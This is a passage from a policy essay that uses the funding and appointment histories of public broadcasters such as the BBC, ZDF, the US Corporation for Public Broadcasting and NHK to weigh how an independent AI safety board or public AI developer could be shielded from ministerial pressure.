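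The Bank of England also fits the insurance theory poorly. Labour made it independent in 1997, days after a landslide victory, when it had little reason to expect defeat. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, argues in the Mercatus Center's *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power* that Conservatives were content to leave interest rates with politicians because they expected Labour to mismanage them and lose office, and that Labour gave up control to protect itself against this. On this account, Labour was limiting its own discretion, much as Kydland and Prescott would have advised, and it benefited while still in office.

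In December 2025, when Reform UK led the national polls and had promised to abolish the licence fee, the UK's Labour government said it was considering its own role in appointing the BBC's board. If it feared that Reform would succeed it, Labour had good reason to give up a power that Reform would inherit.

But the government promised only to consider "whether there should be a change" in its role, as Chivers (2026) complains in *A blueprint for permanent decline*. The Media Reform Coalition (2026), which campaigns against political appointments, objected that ministers would still choose at least the chair. The government also had a simpler reason to raise the subject, because a leaked memo to the BBC's board had just drawn attention to claims that political appointees were interfering in the corporation. Chivers thought that ending such appointments had looked like an easy win. The government's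 later plan to stop the charter expiring fits the insurance theory a little better, although an ordinary ten-year charter starting in 2028 would probably have outlasted the next parliament anyway.

The polls have since changed. By 4 September, only one polling company still put Reform ahead (Herbert, *Just one pollster in the UK has Reform in the lead*, 2026). At the end of November, YouGov put Labour on 25 per cent and the Conservatives and Reform on 22 each (*Voting intention, 29-30 November 2026*, 2026). On 1 October, a cross-party Commons committee called for an end to political appointments (UK Parliament, *BBC Royal Charter Review*, 2026), while the government had yet to settle its proposals. If ministers now decide to keep their power to make these appointments, the insurance theory will look somewhat stronger. But with three parties so close together, Labour could still want insurance,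 so a decision to give up that power would not count against the theory.

### The democratic objection

Suppose a party wins a majority after promising every patient and small business a free AI assistant. Seven unelected people will then decide whether it can keep that promise. The same seven might refuse the army a model when a hostile country already has one as good, or approve another that puts thousands of call-centre staff out of work. Voters who suffer from these decisions about war and livelihoods cannot remove anyone responsible.

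The board in the numerical example treated the harm of 15 as a fact and counted it in full. But that figure is partly a judgement about how much a stolen bank account matters compared with a late diagnosis, and expertise in computer science gives nobody special authority to make that judgement. Self-interest may also make experts too cautious, because people will blame them for a disaster but hardly anyone will blame them for a benefit that never arrived. And if governments grant independence when they expect to lose an election, the board may protect a defeated party's choices from the people who have just voted against them.

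Tucker takes this objection seriously in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, writing that voters can throw out a bad government and keep their faith in the system, but "we cannot vote out our unelected governors". So when independent bodies fail, people may turn against the system itself. He also doesn't think expertise justifies independence, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians.

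Tucker (2018) argues in *Unelected Power* that independence can be justified when it makes credible a promise that politicians cannot credibly make themselves. An expert whose reputation depends on carrying out a mandate has less reason to break the promise than a politician who needs to be popular at the next election. Since most of government has some problem of this kind, Tucker adds further conditions. The public must broadly agree on the purpose, and the independent body must not make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. After public debate, the legislature must also set a clear objective that outsiders can monitor.

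Inflation policy meets these conditions fairly well, and AI safety decisions meet them only in part:

| Condition | Inflation | AI safety decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians cannot credibly commit themselves | Met | Met, at least before elections |
| The public broadly agrees on the purpose | Mostly met | Met for preventing mass harm, but not for how much delay is acceptable |
| No big choices about values or distribution | Mostly met, though interest rates affect savers and borrowers differently | Partly met for testing, but not for decisions about how much risk to accept |
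| A clear objective that outsiders can monitor | Met, for example by a target of 2 per cent a year | Not met |

Failing the last condition matters most. Anyone can compare the published inflation rate with the target, but AI safety has no monthly index, and the worst harms may be so rare that several years without one prove little. A board told to keep models "safe" would have to decide for itself how much risk was acceptable, and Tucker wants elected politicians to make that kind of choice.

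A vague objective also makes it easier for ministers to take control through appointments. Tucker's example is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has to protect investors, keep markets fair and help companies raise capital. The first Trump administration appointed a chair who planned to put more weight on raising capital, and it did not need to change the law to do so. The five unranked goals in Sanders's bill would let a future President do the same.

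Bank supervision resembles AI safety work more closely than setting interest rates does. Supervisors say they cannot publish what they know about a weak bank because doing so might start a run on it. Parliament therefore cannot judge their work until a bank has failed. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it incompatible with democratic values. An AI safety team would have a similar reason for secrecy, because a full account of how users could misuse a model would help them do it.

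For financial stability, Tucker proposes that politicians decide how severe a shock the system must survive, and that officials make sure it can. A similar approach might work for AI. Parliament could require, for instance, that a team of outside specialists with a fixed budget and two months of access be unable to get working attack software out of a model. Members could debate whether two months was enough, and outsiders could check whether the team had failed. The test would cover only the dangers parliament had thought of, and a developer might learn to pass it without making the model much safer. But it would replace an open-ended judgement about safety with a question that a board could answer in public.

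The board would still need the power to hold back a model until it passed the test, because otherwise a minister could get round the test by setting an early release date. Under Tucker's conditions, elected politicians rather than the board should decide whether the army or the hospitals get the model first, because that deployment decision is about values and distribution.

His other rules are easier for a developer to follow. Board members should each have one vote, and they should publish the principles that guide their discretion. A body with several missions should have a separate committee for each, with most members sitting on only one, so that the most visible mission does not crowd out the rest. At a developer, this would stop the people responsible for income from also controlling the tests. The law should also settle in advance who can extend the body's powers in an emergency.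 The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book, draws attention to the duty of politicians who think an independent body is failing to say so publicly and explicitly. A minister who wanted the April release would then have to argue for it publicly before the election.

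## How public broadcasters are funded, and how funding has been used against them

A government that dismisses a broadcaster's chair has to announce it, and journalists will ask why. A government that gives the broadcaster less money than it needs can blame the state of the public finances, and may even be telling the truth. This often makes money a cheap way to override an independent body, though how cheap depends on the rules that fix the body's income. Democracies mostly use six kinds of rule:

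| Mechanism | Who sets the sum | How often | Who can withhold or cut it | What the broadcaster can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence fee (UK) | Ministers | Every five or six years | Ministers | Protest publicly |
| Household levy (Germany) | An expert commission recommends a rate and 16 state parliaments approve it | Every four years | Any one state, by refusing an increase | Go to the Constitutional Court |
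| Earmarked tax (Sweden, Finland) | Parliament | For eight years in Sweden; by a standing law in Finland | Parliament, by changing the law | Lobby all parties |
| Yearly budget vote (Australia, Canada) | The government proposes and parliament votes | Every year, sometimes within a longer plan | The government, in any budget | Wait for the next election |
| Advance appropriation (US, until 2025) | Congress | Every year, for two years ahead | Congress, by cancelling the money | Lobby Congress |
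| Commercial income or endowment | Customers or financial markets | Continuously | Customers, or a state that changes the law | Find other customers |

The licence fee that British viewers pay passes through the government before it reaches the BBC. According to the BBC's *Television Licence Fee Trust Statement* (2026), the corporation's collectors pay the fees into the Consolidated Fund, the state's main account, and the culture department pays a matching sum back as a grant. The sum was £3.879 billion in the year to March 2026. German broadcasters run their own collection service, so the levy never enters a state budget.

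Sweden and Finland replaced their licence fees with taxes on individuals. A Swede pays 1 per cent of taxable income up to a low ceiling, and the money goes into an account outside the state budget. An earmark like this prevents a finance minister from spending the money on something else, but parliament can still lower the amount. Finland's parties agreed in 2024 to suspend the yearly inflation increase for their broadcaster, Yle, from 2025 to 2027. Governments can also cut funding when they change how it is collected. When Denmark decided in 2018 to replace its licence fee with taxation, its government and allies also agreed to cut the broadcaster DR's funding by 20 per cent over five years.

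Funding voted each year gives a broadcaster the least protection. On the eve of Australia's 2013 election, Tony Abbott promised no cuts to the ABC, the national broadcaster. In November 2014 his government cut the ABC's budget by A$254 million over five years. Canada's government cut the CBC's funding by C$115 million a year in the 2012 budget, and a new government more than reversed the cut in 2016. Both governments that made cuts were also cutting other spending, so it is hard to know how much of either cut was a response to news coverage.

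### Germany's expert commission

Germany has gone furthest in taking the calculation of how much broadcasters need away from politicians. The Commission for Determining the Financial Needs of the Broadcasters (KEF, from its German initials) has 16 members, one named by each state. They serve for five years and include auditors, economists and broadcasting lawyers.

The broadcasters first tell the commission how much money they expect to need. Its members check that the plans fall within the broadcasters' legal remit and that the estimates are economical. They may question the cost of a studio but not the quality of a programme. After hearing from the broadcasters and the states, they publish a report that recommends a monthly levy for the next four-year period. The heads of the 16 state governments then put the figure into a treaty between the states, which all 16 state parliaments must approve.

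So no minister chooses the figure, but any one state can stop it from taking effect. Saxony-Anhalt alone blocked an increase in 2020, and the Constitutional Court then imposed it. Several states refused the next recommendation in 2024, and the national broadcasters ARD and ZDF went back to the court (Jäckel 2026, *Eine kleine Geschichte der Rundfunkjustiz*).

The commission had recommended raising the levy from €18.36 a month to €18.94 from January 2025. Early in 2026 it lowered its recommendation to €18.64, starting in 2027. SatelliFax's *Karlsruhe verschiebt Urteil zum Rundfunkbeitrag erneut* (2026) reports that the states have implemented neither figure, and the levy will still be €18.36 in January 2027. The court held a hearing in June 2026 and expects to rule in the first quarter of 2027. It has to consider both the states' refusal and whether the commission was entitled to lower its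 own recommendation.

The levy raised about €8.72 billion in 2025, according to *Erträge aus Rundfunkbeitrag sinken um 20 Millionen Euro* (2026). Refusing the increase of 58 cents a month, or 3.2 per cent, has therefore cost the broadcasters and the media regulators who share the levy roughly €275 million a year. Even if the broadcasters win, they will have gone two years without the increase. The states have discussed a reform under which a recommendation would take effect unless enough of them objected, but SatelliFax reports that individual states have blocked that too.

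Swiss voters can decide the household broadcasting fee themselves. In March 2026 they rejected a proposal to cut it from 335 francs a year to 200. The broadcaster still faces a smaller cut, to 300 francs by 2029, which the government had promised before the vote to weaken support for the proposal.

### The BBC settlements of 2010 and 2015

The British system has no expert commission, and ministers have twice settled the BBC's income within a few days. On 20 October 2010 the government announced that it had "struck a deal" with the BBC, according to UK Parliament's *MPs to question BBC on licence fee settlement* (2010). The licence fee would stay at £145.50 for six years. Prosser writes that the BBC also agreed to pay for the World Service, which the Foreign Office had funded, for a unit that monitors foreign media, and for part of the Welsh-language channel S4C. Money set aside to help viewers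 switch to digital television would go to rural broadband.

The BBC accepted the deal partly to avoid paying for the free licences that the state gave to people over 75, as ministers had first proposed. Digital TV Europe's *BBC sees licence fee frozen as harsh times loom* put the cost of those licences at about £556 million. The BBC Trust, then the corporation's governing body, fought the proposal and the government dropped it. Tony Hall, who became director-general in 2013, told MPs that the deal left the BBC's budget 24 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with inflation.

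The proposal about the over-75s came back five years later. In evidence published as the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *BBC Annual Report 2018-19, TV Licences for over-75s and Reality TV* (2019), Hall recalled John Whittingdale, the culture secretary, calling to say that he had lost the argument inside government and that the BBC would have to take on the cost. Hall replied, "That is nuclear". The department briefed the BBC on 29 June 2015, and Whittingdale announced the agreement to the Commons on 6 July (*BBC Licence Fee for Over 75s*, 2015).

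Hall spent the intervening week bargaining. The government agreed to let the fee rise with inflation, to stop taking money for broadband and to close a loophole that let people watch the BBC's catch-up service without a licence. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, valued these concessions at about £200 million, £130 million and £150 million a year respectively. He added the BBC's own savings and extra commercial income to reach roughly the £700 million that the free licences would cost. That total overstates what the deal gave the BBC, because the BBC could have made those savings anyway. The concessions came to about £480 million, and Hall said that closing the loophole had brought in only half the expected money.

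The episode also shows how haste can weaken a broadcaster's own governance. Collins pointed out that the minutes recorded no meeting of the full executive board to approve the deal. According to the minutes, the Trust would not oppose the agreement but would not endorse the process. Hall insisted that the Trust had agreed on the Saturday night, and told the committee that the idea of refusing was "risible". The government was reviewing the BBC's charter at the time, so refusing the deal would have meant a fight with the people about to rewrite it.

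The deal shifted the cost of free licences to the BBC, along with the political blame for restricting them. A 2017 Act made the BBC responsible for the concession, and in June 2019 it announced that it would keep free licences only for over-75s who received pension credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners. In its response to a parliamentary committee, published by UK Parliament, the government said it was "disappointed". The committee had found no automatic assumption in the 2015 correspondence that the BBC would keep paying for all over-75s, and its report, carried by WiredGov, called it "disingenuous" for ministers to suggest otherwise. A government could do the same to an AI developer by making it pay for free access in every school, then criticising it when it limited the service.

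A House of Lords committee objected to secret funding settlements and wanted an independent body to set the licence fee, according to The Courier's *Over-75s TV licence burden ‘should not have been handed to BBC’*. Ministers did not create one. In January 2022 they froze the fee at £159 for two years, after which it was to rise with inflation. In December 2023 they used a lower inflation figure than expected and allowed a rise of 6.7 per cent instead of about 9 per cent, which cost the BBC about £90 million a year. Ministers therefore have some room to cut funding even under a multi-year settlement.

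The National Audit Office's *BBC savings and reinvestment* calculates that licence income fell by 26 per cent in real terms, or £1.3 billion, between 2016-17 and 2025-26. Ministers caused only part of this, because people have also been giving up their licences. The BBC expects to be saving £700 million a year by March 2027 and plans at least another £500 million by March 2029. Its audience reach and reputation for trustworthiness declined over part of this period, as they did at other British media, and the auditors found that the BBC could not measure whether the cuts had contributed. An AI developer might have similar trouble telling whether a smaller safety team had made its models more dangerous.

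### The plan to charge streaming households

Fewer households are buying a TV licence, a problem that no settlement on the fee's price can solve. A household needs a licence to watch live television on any service or to use the BBC's own streaming service, and fewer people do either. Advanced Television's *BBC* (2026) quotes the corporation's chair, Samir Shah, as saying that fewer than 80 per cent of households contribute, although nearly all adults use the BBC. Licence sales fell by 576,000 in the year to March 2026, about twice the previous year's fall.

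On 29 November 2026 the Sunday Times reported that the government planned to extend the £180 licence fee to households that use Netflix, Disney+ and similar services, even if they never watch the BBC. *UK streaming viewers may pay the BBC licence fee* (Stan, 2026) relays that people who use only YouTube or TikTok would be exempt, that the change would start in 2028 at the earliest and that Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, would announce it before Christmas. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs on 30 November that "we haven't made a decision" (Hibbs, 2026, *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*). By 5 December the government had not published a White Paper setting out its decisions.

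The research company Ampere Analysis estimates that extending the licence fee to streaming could bring the BBC another £1.6 billion a year, equal to almost nine million more households paying £180 each (Priestley, 2026, *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion*). This would more than replace the BBC's real-terms loss of the past decade, but it would also make the BBC dependent on an unpopular new charge. More than 600,000 people have signed a petition against the charge, and Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, opposes it, so a change of government could put the money at risk.

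More people would pay under the plan, but the government would still set the fee. In its 2025 consultation paper, the UK government said it still supported multi-year settlements "decided by the government", though it was considering a more transparent process. It also ruled out a new household tax, funding from general taxation and a levy on the revenues of streaming companies. These exclusions don't rule out a German-style process, because an independent commission could recommend the level of a licence fee as easily as that of a household levy.

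### Why advance funding failed in the United States

Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 as a private, non-profit body that would pass federal money to local radio and television stations. President Richard Nixon soon came to see the national programmes as hostile. In September 1971, after public television had hired two journalists Nixon disliked, a White House memo recorded that he wanted to cut off all its funding immediately.

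On 30 June 1972 Nixon vetoed a bill authorising $155 million for the corporation over two years. He said in his veto message that public broadcasting had become too centralised and that local stations should have more control. This was a useful public reason because many people in the stations agreed with it. Nixon then signed a bill authorising $45 million for one year. The public did not see the internal memos until 1979.

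From 1975 Congress funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting*, this was meant to let the corporation make long-term programming decisions without the pressures of a one-year budget cycle. In March 2025 Congress approved $535 million for the fiscal year that would begin in October 2026. A president angry about a programme that spring could not have stopped the next two years' money by vetoing a new budget.

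Congress can cancel funding it has already approved for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. In 1995 a new Republican majority cancelled $37 million of the corporation's funding for 1996 and $55 million for 1997. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order to end federal funding of the broadcasters NPR and PBS, accusing them of bias. On 3 June he asked Congress to cancel the corporation's advance funding, and another Republican majority cancelled all of it. USAFacts' *What’s in the Rescissions Act of 2025?* puts the total at about $1.07 billion, covering two full years.

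The Senate approved the wider package, which also cut foreign aid, by 51 votes to 48, and the House approved it by 216 to 213 (Fortune, 2025). Two switched votes in either chamber would have defeated it. The package became law on 24 July as the *Rescissions Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

Cancelling the corporation's money took fewer Senate votes than granting it. An ordinary spending bill usually needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority prolongs debate to prevent a vote. Under a 1974 budget law, however, the Senate can approve a president's request to cancel funding, called a rescission, by a simple majority. This allowed one party to cancel money that had needed support from both parties to pass.

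The money was also still in the Treasury. The rescission text printed by GovInfo cancels sums "made available" for fiscal year 2026, which would not begin until October. The Act did not affect the 2025 money, which the corporation had already received. Although its funding had been approved two years in advance, the corporation had only about ten weeks' notice that the 2026 money would not come.

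The Corporation for Public Broadcasting announced on 1 August that it would wind down. Its board later chose to dissolve it instead of keeping it as a shell, as MPR News' *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence* (2026) reports. The Washington Examiner's *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (2026) dates the vote to 10 December and its announcement to 5 January. The board feared that somebody could misuse a dormant corporation for political ends. Trump had already tried to remove three board members.

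CJR's *What the Dissolution of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting Means* (2026) traces the plan to end the corporation's funding to Project 2025, a programme the conservative Heritage Foundation published before the election. Congress voted for the cut openly, and a legislature is entitled to stop paying for something. But the president had asked for the cut because of what the broadcasters put on air, and no rule about advance funding could separate a legitimate budget choice from a punishment.

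Most of the more than 1,500 local stations survived the closure of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting because they had other income. Federal money had provided about 15 per cent of the system's revenue, though some rural stations relied on it for more than half of theirs. Listeners' donations protected the larger stations better than Congress's practice of approving the corporation's funding two years in advance did.

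### What a frontier developer would cost

A public AI developer would need far more money than any broadcaster. Alphabet, which owns Google and trains the Gemini models, spent about $91 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly on servers and data centres. At $1.30 to the pound, that is £70 billion, or 18 times the BBC's annual licence income. Alphabet planned to spend roughly twice as much in 2026.

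Much of that equipment runs Google's search engine and serves its cloud customers, so a public developer could manage with less. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which roughly $5 billion went on research and training. If Britain's 28 million or so households shared the cost equally, the levy would be:

| Developer's yearly budget | Levy per household | Compared with the £180 licence fee |
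|---|---|---|
| £5 billion | £179 | About the same |
| £10 billion | £357 | Twice as much |
| £20 billion | £714 | Four times as much |
| £70 billion | £2,500 | 14 times as much |

The smallest budget roughly matches what OpenAI spent on computing in 2024, and would probably leave a new developer well behind the current leaders. A more plausible minimum is £10 billion to £20 billion, though nobody outside the companies knows the figure well. If a fifth of households did not pay, as with the BBC, a budget of £10 billion would cost the others about £446 each. Voters who object to paying £180 for a broadcaster nearly everyone uses would be unlikely to accept that.

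These costs also grow too quickly for a settlement of the kind broadcasters receive. Alphabet's capital spending rose from about $32 billion in 2023 to $91 billion in 2025, while a settlement linked to consumer prices would have risen by about 6 per cent. Ministers could guarantee a broadcaster's income for five years because a studio costs much the same from one year to the next. An AI developer with a five-year settlement would either fall behind or keep asking ministers for more money. Each request would give ministers a chance to ask for something in return, such as the release of a model by a certain date, and they could delay their answer to put pressure on the developer.

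Several states could share the cost. The European Union has about 200 million households, so a developer with a budget of £20 billion a year would cost each household £100 a year. But if every national parliament had to approve each increase, as Germany's state parliaments must for the broadcasting fee, any one of them could delay it.

### Computing power, endowments and sales

A state could avoid some of this by paying for the developer's computers in advance. Parliament might vote £20 billion to buy the chips and give them to the developer. A later government could not cancel that money the way Congress cancelled the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's funding, because it would already be spent.

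However, newer AI chips quickly outperform older ones, and companies typically write chips off over five or six years. A data centre drawing one gigawatt all year also uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs £876 million at £100 per megawatt-hour. A minister could leave the developer owning machines it could not afford to run. The developer would also depend on Nvidia or another chip supplier, and on the US government, which controls exports of the best chips. Renting capacity from a cloud company would avoid the cost of owning machines, but that company might well be a competitor.

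An endowment protects a body better the longer its income lasts. One proposal for British public-interest news would create an endowment of £20 billion. Spending 4 per cent a year would provide £800 million, about a fifth of the BBC's licence income. That would support a very large newsroom indefinitely, but it would not quite pay the electricity bill for the one-gigawatt data centre. At the same rate, a developer that needed £10 billion a year would require an endowment of £250 billion, equal to about 64 years of BBC licence income.

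A smaller fund that the developer spent down would be more realistic. With £50 billion in trust, it could spend £10 billion a year for five years, enough to last through one British parliament. Parliament could still pass an Act to take the money back, but seizing assets from a separate legal body is more conspicuous than cancelling a future payment. The trustees would then become the obvious people for a government to influence. They would also have to choose investments, and if they bought shares in AI companies, the developer's income would depend partly on its rivals' success.

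Sales would reduce the developer's need for public money. Channel 4, a state-owned British broadcaster, earns about £1 billion a year, mainly from advertising. Ministers therefore have no grant to cut, but they still tried to sell the channel in 2021 and 2022, before a new culture secretary dropped the plan. The channel's income also depends on the advertising market. In 2023 its revenue fell by about a tenth, and it ran a deficit of £52 million.

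An AI developer charging £20 a month would need almost 42 million subscribers to raise £10 billion a year, well above the number of British households. It would have to sell abroad and to large organisations, probably including government departments that ministers control. Relying on sales would also change its attitude to risk. If a new model would raise its £10 billion income by a fifth, three more months of testing would cost it £500 million in lost income, and its managers might want the April release as much as the minister did.

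Protecting the safety work may be more practical than protecting the whole developer. A testing team with a budget of £200 million a year would need an endowment of £5 billion, or an annual levy of about £7 per household. Neither the minister nor the sales department could then punish the testers for a refusal by cutting their pay. But the team would also need a guaranteed share of the developer's computers, because it has to run a model to show that it is unsafe.

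## Who appoints and removes the people in charge

An endowment would stop a minister from cutting the testers' pay, but somebody would still have to choose who runs the tests. A partisan appointment is hard to criticise because nearly every appointee has some qualification for the post. How quickly a government gains control through appointments depends on how many seats it fills, how long members serve and whether anyone can dismiss them early.

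Public broadcasters divide these powers in very different ways:

| Body | Who fills the seats | Length of term | Who chooses the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC board (14 seats) | Ministers fill five and the board fills nine | Up to four years for ministers' choices, renewable once | The board |
| ZDF television council, Germany (60) | Social groups send 40 members and public authorities send 20 | Four years | The council, by a three-fifths majority |
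| Foundation that owns Sweden's broadcasters | The government, from names the parties put forward | Usually eight years | The boards of the companies it owns |
| NHK board of governors, Japan (12) | The prime minister, with parliament's consent | Three years, renewable | The governors, by nine votes of 12 |
| US Corporation for Public Broadcasting (9), until it dissolved | The President, with the Senate's consent | Six years | The board |

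### The BBC board and the Sharp case

The *BBC Charter* in force since 2017 gives the BBC a board of ten non-executive members and four executives. Ministers run the appointment of the chair and four Nation Members, one each for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the board chooses the rest. In November 2026, for example, Jayne-Anne Gadhia, a former head of Virgin Money, joined as a non-executive for four years, and the BBC's head of programmes took an executive seat, according to Linden (2026) in *BBC appoints Rhuanedd Richards as Director of Nations*.

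Ministers cannot fill a majority of seats on the BBC's board through ordinary appointments, and they cannot add seats without the BBC's agreement. The charter also forbids board members to seek or take instructions from ministers.

Ministers gain more from choosing the chair than a count of board seats suggests. In the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, said that the chair selects the director-general and the board then approves the choice. She has no role in it. But a minister who picks the right chair has considerable influence over who runs the BBC.

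The charter requires a "fair and open competition" for the chair, under a code that covers most British public appointments. A panel interviews the candidates and tells ministers which ones it considers suitable, and ministers make the choice. Richard Sharp's appointment in 2021 showed how much this process can miss.

Sharp was a former Goldman Sachs banker who had given the Conservative Party more than £400,000. In late 2020 he told the prime minister, Boris Johnson, that he wanted to apply for the job. He also told Johnson that he was about to introduce Sam Blyth, a distant cousin of Johnson's, to Simon Case, the head of the civil service. Blyth was offering to guarantee a loan to Johnson, reportedly of up to £800,000. Sharp mentioned none of this to the interview panel, or to the Commons committee that questioned him in January 2021 and supported his appointment.

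The Sunday Times revealed the introduction two years later. Adam Heppinstall, the barrister who investigated for the Commissioner for Public Appointments, reported on 28 April 2023 that Sharp had twice broken the code by failing to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Sharp resigned the same day and said the breach had been inadvertent. Heppinstall did not conclude that Sharp got the job because of the loan. But he criticised press leaks that had named Sharp as the government's favourite before the competition opened, because they may have discouraged others from applying.

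By then Sharp had served more than half of his four-year term. The competition, the panel and the committee hearing had all relied on what he chose to disclose, and a newspaper discovered what he had left out. The chair of an AI developer might have ties to a minister that are harder to see than a loan, such as a promise of a later job or shares in a company that would profit from an early release.

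### Boards drawn from social groups, foundations and parliaments

German public broadcasters give most of the seats on their councils to organisations outside government. Churches, trade unions, employers, sports federations, environmental groups and others send members to the television council of ZDF, one of the two national broadcasters. The 16 states send one member each, and the federal government and local authorities send two each. These 20 members make up exactly one third of the council, the ceiling the Constitutional Court set for government representatives in 2014.

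A candidate for director-general of ZDF needs 36 of the council's 60 votes. The 20 members from public authorities cannot elect a candidate alone, and they need five allies to block one. They have often been able to find allies because council members have traditionally met before sessions in two "circles of friends", one close to the Christian Democrats and the other to the Social Democrats. These circles include members sent by churches or charities. State parliaments also decide by law which groups get a seat.

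In 1926 the Crawford Committee rejected a BBC board made up of interest-group representatives because it expected them to have divided loyalties. ZDF deals with this problem partly by giving no single interest more than a few of the 60 votes on its council. A council of that size could elect the head of an AI developer and question that person twice a year, but it would be badly suited to deciding within a week whether a newly discovered fault should delay a release.

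Sweden puts a foundation between the state and its public broadcasters, which are the television company SVT, the radio company SR and the educational broadcaster UR. The foundation owns all three and appoints most of their directors, who hire the chief executives. About half of the foundation's seats come up for appointment after each general election. Governing and opposition parties both nominate members, so even a government that won two elections in a row would not normally control the foundation. If it did, it would still have to wait for the foundation's new members to replace the companies' directors.

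Japan's government has a more direct route to influence because the prime minister appoints all 12 of NHK's governors, though no more than four may belong to the same party. Nine of the 12 must agree on a president. Any four can therefore block a candidate, including a president seeking a second term, even though the rule looks like a safeguard against a partisan choice.

Shinzo Abe became prime minister in December 2012. In November 2013 parliament approved four new NHK governors whom he had nominated, several of them close to him. NHK's president did not seek another term, and that December the governors chose Katsuto Momii, a businessman, to replace him. At his first press conference Momii said of Japan's territorial disputes that when the government said "right", NHK could not say "left". The four new governors could not have elected Momii without the votes of at least five older ones.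 But within a year of taking office, Abe had gained enough votes on the board to block any candidate for president he disliked.

### The arithmetic of staggered terms

Staggered terms end in different years, so no government fills all the seats at once. Suppose earlier governments chose all seven members of an AI developer's board, and a new government fills each seat as it falls vacant. The new government would need four vacancies to appoint a majority.

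On a seven-member board where one seat expires at the end of each year, members serve seven years and a new government needs four years to appoint a majority. If one seat expires every two years, members serve 14 years and the government needs eight. If the government can dismiss members at will, it can have a majority on its first day, however long their terms are.

People also die, fall ill, resign and take better jobs. Suppose each of the original members has a 10 per cent chance of leaving early in any year. With one seat expiring a year, the government has filled three seats by the end of the third year and needs only one of the other four members to have left. Each of those four is still there with a probability of 0.9³, or 0.729. The probability that all four are still there is 0.729⁴, or about 0.28. So there is a 72 per cent chance that the government already has its majority. Counting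 at the end of each year gives:

| Years in office | Chance of a majority, one seat expiring a year | Chance of a majority, one seat expiring every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Under 1% |
| 2 | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 56% |
| 5 | 100% | 68% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |
| **Average wait** | **3.0 years** | **4.6 years** |

Early departures therefore cut the average wait from four years to three on the first board, and from eight years to 4.6 on the second. Longer terms lose more of their protection because members have more years in which to leave. The second board would probably change hands within a five-year parliament, although the average wait would be eight years if nobody left early.

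An early departure rate of ten per cent may be too low for a prominent job. Seven people chaired the BBC between 2001 and 2023, not counting acting chairs, and five of them left before their terms were due to end. Shumeet Banerji, an ordinary board member, resigned in November 2025, about a month before his term would have finished, as BizAsiaLive's *BBC board member Shumeet Banerji steps down* reports. A government can also raise the rate by making the work unpleasant or offering a member something better.

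A fairly simple remedy is to have the remaining board members fill any seat that falls vacant early, with the replacement serving only until the original term would have ended. The wait then goes back to four or eight years.

If one board seat expires each year, a government may not have appointed a majority of the board until the third or fourth year of a five-year parliament. It would then hold that majority just before the next election, when the April release becomes tempting. The arrangement would therefore protect a developer best early in the parliament, when ministers have least reason to interfere.

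The calculation is too pessimistic because it counts every new appointee as an ally of the government. Ministers sometimes keep people appointed under their predecessors. Muriel Gray joined the BBC board as the member for Scotland under a Conservative government, and a Labour government renewed her term from January 2026. The order in the Privy Council's *Muriel Gray reappointed BBC Nation Member for Scotland* (2025) also shows a weakness in the BBC's rules. Ministers may reappoint a serving member once, "at any time", and the new term need not begin when the old one would have ended. A government that expected to lose an election in May could give an ally with a year left a new four-year term in April.

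### Robbie Gibb and the test for dismissal

Robbie Gibb ran the BBC's political programmes before becoming press secretary to Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister. He joined the BBC's board in May 2021 as the member for England. His second term runs from 7 May 2024 to 6 May 2028, according to the government notice *Sir Robbie Gibb reappointed as BBC Board Member for England*.

Labour won the general election on 4 July 2024. Nandy later told MPs that the Conservatives had renewed Gibb's term "just weeks before the general election", according to Parallel Parliament's *BBC Leadership* (2025). The Privy Council had approved the renewal on 13 March, before the election was called and when Gibb's first term was about to run out, so the date is weak evidence of a rush. Whether or not ministers planned it, a Labour government had to keep a Conservative appointee for nearly four years of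 a parliament that can last at most five.

This became a public dispute in November 2025, when the director-general and the head of news resigned. *Panorama*, the BBC's main current affairs programme, had misleadingly edited a speech by Donald Trump, and a leaked memo accused the BBC of wider bias. Gibb sat on the small committee that oversaw editorial standards. Bectu, the largest union at the BBC, demanded his removal and said staff saw him as a "direct block" to the corporation's independence (Televisual). Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, replied that "this crisis has nothing to do with Robbie Gibb" (New Statesman, 2025).

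Several MPs asked Nandy to act when she made a statement to the Commons on 11 November. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript (2025), she answered that the charter set "a strict legal threshold" for dismissing a board member and that she could not do it. Another MP then corrected her, according to Westminster Brief's *Points of Order* (2025), pointing out that the charter lets the minister remove anyone "unable, unfit or unwilling to perform the functions of a member". The Liberal Democrats' *Nandy has made the wrong choice on Robbie Gibb* (2025) called Gibb unfit and urged the prime minister to step in.

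Both sides had a point. The charter lets ministers dismiss a member who is "unfit", but that is a high bar, and Gibb's critics relied more on his politics and alleged influence than on any formal finding of misconduct. If Nandy had stretched the word to cover him, a later government could have used the same reading against a member it disliked. For-cause removal, which allows dismissal only for stated reasons, protects whoever holds the seat. At an AI developer, it would protect a head of safety who refused the April release, but also a board member whom an earlier minister had appointed to push releases through.

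Nandy told MPs on the day of her statement that changes to the committee were coming, and the BBC has since taken a less drastic step by reforming and renaming it. A board that can rearrange its own committees can reduce one member's influence without asking a minister to dismiss anyone, but only if most of the board wants to.

### The attempt to dismiss three American directors

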